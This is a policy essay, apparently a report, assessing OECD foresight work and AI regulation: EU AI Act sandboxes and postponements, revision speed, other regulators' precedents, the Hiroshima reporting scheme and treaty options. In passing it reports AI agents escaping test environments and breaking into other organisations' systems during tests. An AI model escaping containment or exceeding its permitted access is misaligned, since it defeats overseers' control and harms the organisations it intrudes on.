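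The survey relies on governments' own answers, and its questions on agile regulation were new, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. It shows that most members had not taken the advice by early 2024, but not whether the Recommendation influenced those that had. The OECD's attention has since moved towards simplification. Digital Watch's *OECD calls for smarter regulation to boost competitiveness and innovation* describes a report, approved in May 2026, on how excessive and fragmented rules hold back investment. Simpler rules can be easier to revise, but governments still have to revise them to keep them up to date.

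### From application to exit in a sandbox

Regulatory sandboxes are the experiment that governments have tried most often with AI. They typically last about six months, according to Perset and colleagues, and firms get legal advice and relief from some requirements while regulators collect data on whether the existing law fits. Under the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and regulates others, a trial runs as follows:

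1. A company applies, and the authority has three months to answer.
2. The two sides agree on a plan that sets out what they will test, how, for how long and with which safeguards.
3. The company develops or tests the system under supervision. The authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce.
4. The company stays liable for any damage. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it escapes administrative fines.
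5. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence when it seeks approval for the product.

The authority must also report each year on what it has learned, including any advice on changing the Act.

Financial regulators have the longest record with sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported in 2017 that its first two rounds drew 146 applications, of which it accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2020), a Bank for International Settlements paper, found that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering. This is good for the firms, but it is little evidence of whether the rules improved.

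Norway's data protection authority opened an AI sandbox in 2020 and accepted four of the 25 projects that applied in its first round. One came from the national welfare agency, which wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The trial found that the agency could probably use such a system lawfully, but that its legal right to train one on past patients' records was doubtful, a gap in the law that only lawmakers could close.

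A trial can lead to a new rule, but slowly. Japan allowed electric scooters on a university campus in Fukuoka in 2019 under its sandbox scheme, and ran further trials on public roads. Parliament changed the traffic law in 2022, and the new rules took effect in July 2023, almost four years after the first trial. There is little comparable evidence for AI. Perset and colleagues note that regulators lack technical staff, AI products cross the boundaries between agencies, and sandboxes have room for only a few firms. Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025, while thousands of companies will have to comply with the EU AI Act.

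### Which parts of the EU AI Act can change

The AI Act is the best test of whether adjustable rules work for AI, because its drafters expected the technology to change and gave different parts of the law different revision procedures.

| Part of the Act | How the EU can change it |
|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The Commission adds or removes uses within eight fixed areas, unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months |
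| Computing threshold above which a general-purpose model faces extra duties | The same procedure |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office organises a revision, without a vote in Parliament |
| Technical standards | European standards bodies write them, and the Commission decides whether to recognise them |
| Banned uses | Parliament and the Council pass a new law |

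The Commission must review the high-risk list and the bans every year. If it found that AI tools for allocating school places were harming children, it could add those tools to the list without reopening the Act, because education is one of the list's eight areas. It could not add a new area this way.

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, show why lawmakers wanted this flexibility. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 with no specific duties for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, so they had to add a chapter on these models. The chapter sets broad duties and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The code was published in July 2025, two months late but within ten months of the first meeting. Most leading American and European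 developers signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary but the duties are law, so a company that refuses still has to show that it complies with them. The disinformation code had no such legal duties behind it when X, then called Twitter, joined in 2018.

The computing threshold became outdated quickly. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models above that level. The Commission can raise the threshold, but it now covers ordinary commercial products, where it once covered only one or two exceptional models.

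### The postponement of 2026

The Act's duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. They were to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those that judge job applicants or borrowers. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and delayed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the duties were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

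The change was narrower than the headlines suggested. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the existing bans and the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists wider enforcement powers for the AI Office among the main changes.

The official case for calling the delay adaptation is that the EU learned that compliance was more burdensome than expected, because the standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check them. A company that must prove its hiring tool is accurate enough, with no agreed way to measure accuracy, may spend a great deal and still be wrong. Business groups had asked for this remedy, and Business at OECD argued in November 2025 that application dates should move when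 standards are late.

Other parts of the amendment fit the description better. The Act had required companies to ensure that staff understood AI. After complaints that this suited large firms better than small ones, the EU now asks companies only to support such learning. Lawmakers also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that make images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. They cited the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act was passed. The ban also applies to general image generators if such results are foreseeable and the developer has no reasonable safeguards. The EU identified this gap and closed it in a little over a year.

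The postponement was arguably just a delay. The EU had evidence about its own readiness but none about whether high-risk systems had become safer, and it could not have learned from experience with the duties because they had never applied. A standards committee's need for more time does not help a woman rejected by a faulty hiring tool in early 2027. An employer's duty to tell applicants that a high-risk system is assessing them hardly needs a technical standard, yet the EU seems to have postponed it too.

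The way lawmakers set the new date also supports this reading. The Commission first proposed to tie the duties to the standards, according to Leaseurope, the trade association for European leasing companies. A transition period would have begun once the standards were ready, and the duties for stand-alone systems would have started by 2 December 2027 at the latest. That was an adaptive rule of the kind planners use, with a signpost, a trigger and a backstop. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to the standards and made the backstop the fixed start date. This gave companies certainty, but the duties will no longer start earlier if the standards are ready earlier.

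The EU's change to the date for the high-risk duties is better described as a delay. Its institutions were late, and it might have avoided the problem by starting work on the standards sooner. This is awkward for the OECD because it recommends technical standards as one of the flexible tools for keeping up with technology, and here they were slower than the law they were meant to complement.

The deadline for opening sandboxes also moved. Each member state originally had to open one by August 2026, but FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*, written before the final vote, gives the new deadline as 2 August 2027. If a country opens its sandbox that day, takes three months to choose a company and tests its system for six, the first exit report will arrive in May 2028, five months after the duties for stand-alone systems begin. The trials would then come too late to improve those rules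 before they take effect. Countries that start early, as Spain did, can avoid this. The amendment also introduces new sandboxes, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

### How far AI moves during a revision

The length of software tasks that AI can complete gives a rough measure of the gap that regulators have to close. If that length doubles every D months and revising a rule takes T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) during the revision. With a doubling time of four months, a two-year revision gives a factor of 2^6, or 64. Four months is slightly slower than the latest METR estimate, and METR's older average is seven months.

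| Time that passes | Example | Growth if the length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | A typical sandbox trial | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | The 2026 amendment, from proposal to force | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 16 months | The postponement for stand-alone systems | 16 times | 4.9 times |
| 24 months | A fairly quick new law | 64 times | 11 times |
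| 40 months | The original AI Act, from proposal to force | About 1,000 times | About 50 times |

Suppose officials start to revise a rule when AI can handle one-hour tasks, and the revision takes two years. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, it will reach 64 hours by the end, more than a week and a half of a person's work. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach 11 hours. With a six-month revision, the figures are just under three hours and just under two. To keep the growth to a factor of four, a regulator must finish within eight months at the faster pace or 14 at the slower one. The EU managed eight months in 2026, with a deadline approaching and strong pressure from business, but no parliament could work like that all the time.

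These figures don't measure harm. An AI system that can work alone for 64 hours may use that time to correct a museum's catalogue, while a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice in ten seconds. A rule also doesn't become 64 times worse because AI can do tasks 64 times as long. The figures come from software tasks that a computer can check, and they assume that the trend continues.

The arithmetic can show which rules are likely to become outdated. A ban on sexual images of real people without consent means the same thing however capable the system is. A duty to have a person check an AI system's work is more likely to become outdated. Checking an hour's work may take ten minutes, but few employers will pay someone to go through a week and a half of it line by line, so the person may end up signing off without really checking. Thresholds set as an amount of computing or a test score are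 the most likely to become outdated, so these are the parts that need a fast procedure for updating them. The Act has one for its computing threshold, which is good design even if the Commission uses it slowly.

### What other regulators have managed

For decades, some regulators have deliberately revised their rules. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010) studied American rules on health, safety and the environment. They looked for programmes that committed in advance to re-examining a rule and took steps to produce the knowledge needed to do so. They found only a handful, and two of the best were in air pollution and aviation.

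Since it was amended in 1977, the Clean Air Act has required the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent committee of scientists. In 1997 the agency set its first limit for fine particles, which lodge deep in the lungs, after long-term studies had linked them to early deaths. Congress then paid for a research programme to settle the open questions. The agency cut the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

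The review cycle worked, but reviews were rarely on time. The 1997 decision came ten years after the previous revision, and only once the American Lung Association had sued the agency for missing its deadline. A review can also loosen a rule. In 2025, under a new president, the agency announced that it would reconsider the 2024 limit.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents but cannot make rules. It sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. The FAA can order changes to an aircraft within days. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The directive did not fix the software that had pushed the aircraft's nose down, and a second 737 MAX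 crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The OECD presents the aircraft as a failure of regulatory oversight. A regulator can revise a rule quickly and still get it wrong if it relies too heavily on the manufacturer's account of the product, as an AI regulator may have to.

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medicine early, on preliminary evidence, if the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. It approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, on this basis in 2011. The confirming trial found no benefit in 2019, eight years later. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it until 2023, four years after the result. Congress now lets the agency require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants approval.

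These cases support the OECD's claim that rules can improve as evidence arrives, but they are an imperfect guide to AI. A regulator that reviews its dust limits five years late can still catch up, because the effect of dust on the lungs has not changed, whereas an AI regulator that late would be studying products largely out of use.

Aviation is the most useful model because its regulator can act on a single product without changing the general rules. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power. Since August 2026, it has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to fix the model, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can do this without a new law or finished standard, but it must first discover the fault, and the EU has no AI counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board.

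## Whether OECD foresight produces commitments

Nothing the OECD has published about the future of AI is binding, whereas even a rule that a government can revise binds somebody while it is in force. Foresight is therefore open to the charge that governments hold workshops, commission scenarios and publish frameworks instead of making decisions, while companies carry on as before.

Few critics accuse the OECD itself of failing to produce commitments. The media scholar Luke Munn makes the bluntest version of this criticism in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), which dismisses published codes of AI ethics in general as "toothless principles" because nothing happens to anyone who ignores them. Science|Business criticized the OECD more directly, calling its 2024 Framework "rather high-level and abstract". It also noted that since the OECD's 2019 guidelines on neurotechnology, governments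 had mostly issued "a stream of guidelines, declarations and memoranda".

Neurotechnology is a useful case because the OECD acted early, before many people had heard of headbands that read brain activity. Five years later, very few laws covered it. Chile wrote a right to mental privacy into its constitution in 2021, and its supreme court ordered a company to delete brain data in 2023. But Chile's science minister told the Paris meeting in 2024 that her ministry was still working out how to make the right enforceable. Colorado passed a law on brain data that same month. Chile's reform came largely from a campaign by a senator and a group of neuroscientists, so the OECD can claim little credit for the field's best-known law.

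A fair test of the charge is whether the OECD's work leads governments or companies to make promises specific enough that outsiders can see when one is broken, and whether breaking a promise has serious enough consequences that most are kept.

### What the texts ask of governments

The OECD says ministers "welcomed" the Framework in April 2024. At the same meeting they adopted a declaration on science policy, a formal though non-binding OECD instrument, but they gave the Framework no legal form. No country adheres to it, so none has to report what it has done about it.

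The form of a text matters more than the word "welcomed". In June 2026 ministers also welcomed a text on quantum technologies, and this one was a Recommendation of the Council (OECD, 2026). The need for consensus among 38 countries evidently doesn't prevent a formal instrument on an immature technology.

AI received less support at that meeting, where ministers only "noted" three outputs on it: guidance for companies on responsible AI, a pilot of a policy toolkit, and the report that maps the AI Capability Indicators to occupations. The table compares the main texts.

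| Text | Status | What it asks | What follows if a government or company does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles, 2019, revised 2024 | Council Recommendation | Best efforts to apply ten principles | A poor showing in OECD comparisons |
| Anticipatory governance Framework, 2024 | Welcomed by ministers | Consider five elements | Nothing |
| Four AI scenarios, February 2026 | Working paper | Consider the full range of trajectories | Nothing |
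| Due diligence guidance for AI, 2026 | Noted by ministers | Companies check their business for harm | Possibly a complaint under the guidelines for multinationals |
| AI Policy Toolkit, 2026 | Pilot noted by ministers | Nothing in particular | Nothing |

Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes the toolkit as "non-prescriptive". The scenario paper is a working paper, so it commits no government. Only two rows have any consequence, and neither came out of the foresight programme.

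The due diligence guidance helps companies apply the OECD's guidelines for multinationals to AI. Companies don't have to follow those guidelines, but a binding Council decision requires every adhering government to run an office, called a national contact point, to receive complaints about companies that ignore them. A trade union could complain there about an AI hiring tool. The office would offer mediation, though the company could refuse to take part and would face no fine. At the end, the office would publish a statement, putting the company's conduct on public record.

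The statement from the June meeting, OECD's *Getting Industrial Policies Right for Open Markets, Growth and Prosperity* (2026), does not go further. It appeared under the sole responsibility of Finland, which chaired the meeting, so it does not record what all members agreed. According to its paragraph on AI, "continued coordinated work at the OECD and globally" should support responsible use. It does not ask any government to do anything by a set date. The passage on new technologies mentions anticipation once, in reference to changes in workforce and skills.

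The tone of the OECD's work on AI seems not to have changed after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), published on 15 September, is based on interviews with organisations that build and use AI agents. Its stated aim is to strengthen the evidence for future research and policy discussions. The next paper in the series, published on 7 October, reported on a conference in Madrid about AI in healthcare. In November the OECD's review of the digital economy recommended wider access to cloud services and targeted support for smaller firms that want to use AI, according to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). The review counted 1,497 digital policy initiatives in 42 countries in 2025, and AI was the technology they named most often. An initiative can be a law, a strategy or a training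 grant, so the count is weak evidence of obligations.

The firmest statement since the summer is a post on the OECD's AI website, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, of 4 December 2026. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé cite cases of AI agents escaping their test environments and argue that uncertainty does not excuse governments from deciding. They draw on a guide supported by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. When governments cannot estimate a danger's probability, the guide advises them to make society less vulnerable to it, limit how far the harm can spread, and keep the capacity to adapt. The post carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the OECD's official views.

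The OECD was bolder in 2024, when its expert group listed red lines and its consultation on risk thresholds closed on 10 September. It also surveyed experts about thresholds, according to its post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. More than two years later, it does not seem to have proposed any thresholds of its own, so the charge holds for the texts.

### What Finland and Ireland did with their foresight

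Texts that impose no obligations could still change what governments decide. Finland is a good place to look for this effect, since few countries have done more to build foresight into government. The OECD studied Finland's approach with the Finnish authorities and published the results in *Anticipatory Innovation Governance Model in Finland* (2022). OECD staff interviewed officials and politicians, held workshops to check what they had heard, and tested parts of the model in pilot projects.

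They found a strong foresight system with a gap between the knowledge it produced and the decisions ministers took. One reason is the political calendar. After each election the coalition parties negotiate a detailed programme, which largely settles priorities and money for four years. Suppose that in the third year of a term, the government warns in its report on the future that AI may halve the demand for junior clerks. There is still time to help the clerks, but the coalition has already divided its budget and the next election is a year away, so the warning comes too late for that government to act on. Ministries also tend to work separately, while such a change would concern education, employment and tax at once.

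This finding deserves some weight because the OECD promotes foresight, yet it reports here that one of the best foresight systems available often fails to inform decisions. The pilots are weaker evidence because they were small, the OECD helped design them, and they were not compared with similar projects run in the ordinary way.

*Towards a Strategic Foresight System in Ireland* (2021), from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, found interest and some skill in foresight scattered across the public service, but no system to connect them with policy. Ireland's farm research agency, for instance, had produced a study of agricultural technology up to 2035, while other bodies had nothing similar. The OECD's recommendations included training, a clear mandate from the top and links to the policy cycle.

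The Irish review recommended building much of what Finland already had, but Finland's experience suggests this would not be enough. An Irish foresight unit might supply better warnings, but someone in the cabinet would still have to want them when money is available.

### Studies of foresight's effect on policy

*Scenario Planning in Public Policy* (2009), by Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro, reviewed published evaluations of scenario work by public bodies, mostly in Europe. It found plenty of writing on how to construct scenarios but little on what happened to them afterwards. Governments used scenarios mainly in the early stages of policymaking, to raise an issue or frame a debate, and much less to design a measure or choose between options. Many exercises were one-off projects.

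Britain's record is more encouraging. Its Foresight programme gave each project a sponsoring minister, asked the departments concerned for a plan of action, and checked on progress about a year later. A University of Manchester team evaluated the programme in 2006 and concluded that it had directly informed national policy. The usual example is the project on future flooding, published in 2004, which estimated how flood damage would grow over the century under different scenarios. The environment ministry used it to argue for a new strategy and more money.

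Even here it is hard to tell what the foresight caused. In July 2007 the government announced that spending on flood defences would rise to 800 million pounds a year, but floods had hit Hull and Sheffield only days before. Ministers may have acted because of the study, the floods, or both. The study could have mattered by giving them a worked-out plan to use when the public wanted action, though that is a different effect from anticipating the flood.

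For *Critical Success Factors for Government-Led Foresight* (2010), Jonathan Calof and Jack Smith interviewed people who had led government foresight programmes in several countries. The interviewees stressed the importance of a clearly identified client and a link to the current policy agenda. This fits the British case, but people who run a programme are not the best judges of its results. None of these studies compares governments that used foresight with similar ones that did not, so they support only the modest conclusion that foresight influences decisions more often when a named minister has to respond to it.

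The OECD's Framework has no such minister, and the OECD has studied only one technology closely enough to show how countries use the Framework. That technology is synthetic biology, the design of organisms or their parts for a purpose, such as yeast that makes a medicine. *OECD Publishes Policy Paper on Anticipatory Governance for Responsible Innovation* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) summarises the OECD's May 2026 paper on the subject. The OECD reviewed national strategies, advisory bodies, regulatory projects and research programmes, and sorted them under the Framework's five elements. It concluded that governments were beginning to apply anticipatory principles but that implementation was uneven across countries.

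The OECD used the Framework to classify what governments were doing, which is a weak test of its influence. A country that set up a biotechnology advisory board in 2015 could appear as an example of strategic intelligence even if nobody there had read the Framework. To find out what the Framework changed, the OECD would need to ask which measures governments adopted after April 2024 and what prompted them. The OECD was at least honest in reporting uneven results, and two years is a short time for a document with no specific requests to influence governments.

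### Soft texts that became law

The best defence of the OECD is that its non-binding texts become binding law elsewhere. The clearest case is its definition of an AI system, which the Council revised in November 2023 while the European Union was finishing the AI Act. The Act's negotiators adopted almost the same wording. Because the definition decides which products the law covers, the OECD helped decide who could be fined under it. A formula that an employer writes to rank applicants by years of experience falls outside the definition, while a tool that infers from past hiring whom to invite falls inside it and brings its owner legal duties.

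The AI Principles, which use the same definition, also show that the OECD can revise a text. In May 2024 the Council amended them to address generative AI. It added concerns about false information and the environment, and strengthened the principle on safety. That principle now says people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This seems sensible after the agent incidents of 2026, and it resembles one of the limits the campaign for red lines wants in a treaty. But the words "as appropriate" qualify it, and governments don't have to show that developers comply.

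The OECD has since begun to measure how governments act on the Principles. The OECD.AI Index, published in February (OECD, 2026), combines figures on national AI capabilities with indicators of how far governments have carried out the Recommendation. A low score may embarrass a minister, as poor results on the OECD's school tests have embarrassed several education ministers. But because the index covers a country's whole AI sector, a government could presumably raise its score by buying computers as well as by protecting people from harm.

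These successes belong to the OECD's standard-setting. The Council revised both the definition and the Principles after ChatGPT had shown that they needed it, which is decent routine updating but hardly anticipation. The OECD makes a narrower claim for its foresight programme, that the four scenarios "contributed empirical foresight" to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 independent experts guided that report, and the OECD was among the bodies that nominated them, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The report reaches ministers and is probably the most widely shared account of AI risk that governments have, but like the scenarios it is advisory, and by design it recommends no particular policies.

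### Company reports under the Hiroshima process

The Hiroshima process comes closest to a promise that outsiders can check. In 2023 the G7 group of large, rich democracies, then chaired by Japan, agreed a code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as assessing risks before release and sharing information about incidents. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor what the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) calls the code's "voluntary application". The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and opened it to all in February 2025.

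Companies fill in the questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers, so anyone can compare them. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms, but not Meta or xAI.

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the first 20 submissions. According to a press release carried by Reuters (2025), many organisations were using increasingly elaborate tests, such as deliberately attacking their systems to find weaknesses, and large technology firms did more than small ones to assess risks to society as a whole. Few companies outside the largest had tools to mark AI-generated content. Nobody had collected this useful information in one format before, but companies chose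 what to report about themselves, and a listing on the OECD's website is neither an endorsement nor a certificate, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

The only consequence for a company that doesn't report is that it is missing from the list. The OECD cannot fine it, and no G7 government is required to ask why it didn't report. Companies that do report are invited to update their answers each year.

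Participation has not grown much. The first round produced 25 reports, and the count was still 25 organisations on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, a Washington group that campaigns for AI rules. Later that month the G7's digital ministers praised "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the scheme. The published reports do not support that phrase, but the ministers may have been counting companies that joined the pilot of a new version. The OECD (2026) launched that version at the same time, in a shorter form meant to attract small and medium-sized firms. This will probably add participants, but the risks that worried the G7 in 2023 came mainly from a few large developers, most of which were already taking part.

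Reports for the next OECD analysis were due on 1 September 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both promised at the start to take part, had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The code's actions include reporting incidents, so the new answers will be a good test of the scheme. The framework will offer more than a press release if the answers explain what went wrong and what each company changed, but Munn's adjective will apply to it if they describe only policies and committees.

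### How the OECD got binding rules on bribery and tax

Twice in recent decades the OECD has moved from non-binding texts to a treaty. The move on bribery began in the United States, where more than 400 companies admitted in the mid-1970s to questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress made bribing foreign officials a crime in 1977. American exporters then complained that they were losing contracts to European rivals, some of which could claim foreign bribes as a tax-deductible expense. In 1988 Congress told the government to seek an agreement through the OECD.

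The OECD Council adopted a non-binding Recommendation on bribery in 1994 and another in 1996 against tax deductions for bribes. Governments signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997, and it took effect in 1999. Members examine one another in rounds. Officials from two countries visit a third, question its prosecutors and write a report. The country under review can comment on the report but cannot block it.

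Those reviews have had some effect. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the defence company BAE. The OECD's working group on bribery criticised the decision, sent examiners in 2008 and published a harsh report on Britain's outdated law. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. Enforcement is still patchy. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, counted only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers in 2022. In 2025 President Trump suspended new American enforcement for several months.

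The tax case moved faster. In 2012 British members of parliament questioned Starbucks, Amazon and Google about how little tax they paid, while governments were short of money after the financial crisis. The G20, a group of the largest economies, backed an OECD plan in 2013. The OECD estimated that profit-shifting cost governments between 100 and 240 billion dollars a year. In June 2017 more than 60 governments signed a treaty that amended many of their two-country tax treaties without renegotiating each one.

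The same project produced a reporting scheme that contrasts with Hiroshima. Multinational groups with revenue of at least 750 million euros must report their profits, taxes and staff in every country where they operate. National laws make this compulsory and set the penalties. Tax offices exchange the reports, and the OECD reviews whether each country has met its obligations.

Both treaties had conditions that AI lacks in 2026.

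| Condition | Foreign bribery | Corporate tax avoidance | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pressed for binding rules | The United States | The G20 | No major power |
| What a government gained if others joined | Its exporters lost fewer contracts | More tax revenue | Less pressure to race, which is hard to measure |
| How outsiders could spot a breach | Payments leave records, and bribery is a defined crime | Tax offices can compare accounts | Tests are noisy, and the developer usually runs them |
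| Earlier soft law | Recommendations of 1994 and 1996 | A model tax treaty, first drafted in 1963 | AI Principles of 2019 |
| Important absentee | China | The United States, which did not sign the treaty | China, which is not an OECD member |

The last two rows are smaller obstacles for AI, because soft law already exists and each treaty worked tolerably without one very large economy. The lack of a sponsor is the greater obstacle. In the bribery case, the most powerful member had bound its own companies and wanted everyone else bound too. On AI, the United States government prefers that companies police themselves, and it can block any Recommendation it dislikes.

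The European Union could in theory push for a treaty as the United States did, since its AI Act puts duties on European firms that foreign rivals escape in other markets. But European firms have mostly asked for lighter duties at home, and the EU postponed some of them in 2026. Foreign developers who sell in Europe must also obey the Act, so European firms have less reason to campaign for a treaty than American exporters had in the 1980s.

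A nearly as serious problem is that compliance would be hard to measure. An examiner on a bribery review can ask how many cases prosecutors opened and how many ended in conviction, but an examiner on an AI review would have to ask whether a model was dangerous, which even the companies struggle to answer. Examiners could more easily check whether a country requires developers to report break-ins by AI agents, how soon developers must report them, and what the country's ministers did with the reports.

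A binding treaty does not guarantee a result either. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from both the EU and the OECD, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. In *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, written for the Council of Europe's assembly, the French member of parliament Marietta Karamanli (2026) was still urging governments to ratify it so that it could enter into force. The assembly regularly debates the OECD's work with delegates from the parliaments of other OECD countries. Her draft resolution calls on governments to ensure that no employer dismisses anyone solely because of an automated decision, and asks the OECD for regional indicators, a scorecard comparing countries, and deeper analysis. It treats the two bodies as complementary, with the Council of Europe setting legal standards and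 the OECD providing policy tools.

The OECD could go a little beyond that role without a treaty. Its 1994 Recommendation on bribery was not binding, but it came with a working group that followed up on what governments did. A Recommendation on AI incidents could ask members to set a reporting deadline for developers and let officials from other countries examine how the deadline worked. It would ban nothing, so members that disagree about AI's future might accept it. Under the OECD's rules, the United States could abstain and let the others go ahead, but the agreement would then not cover the country with most of the leading laboratories.
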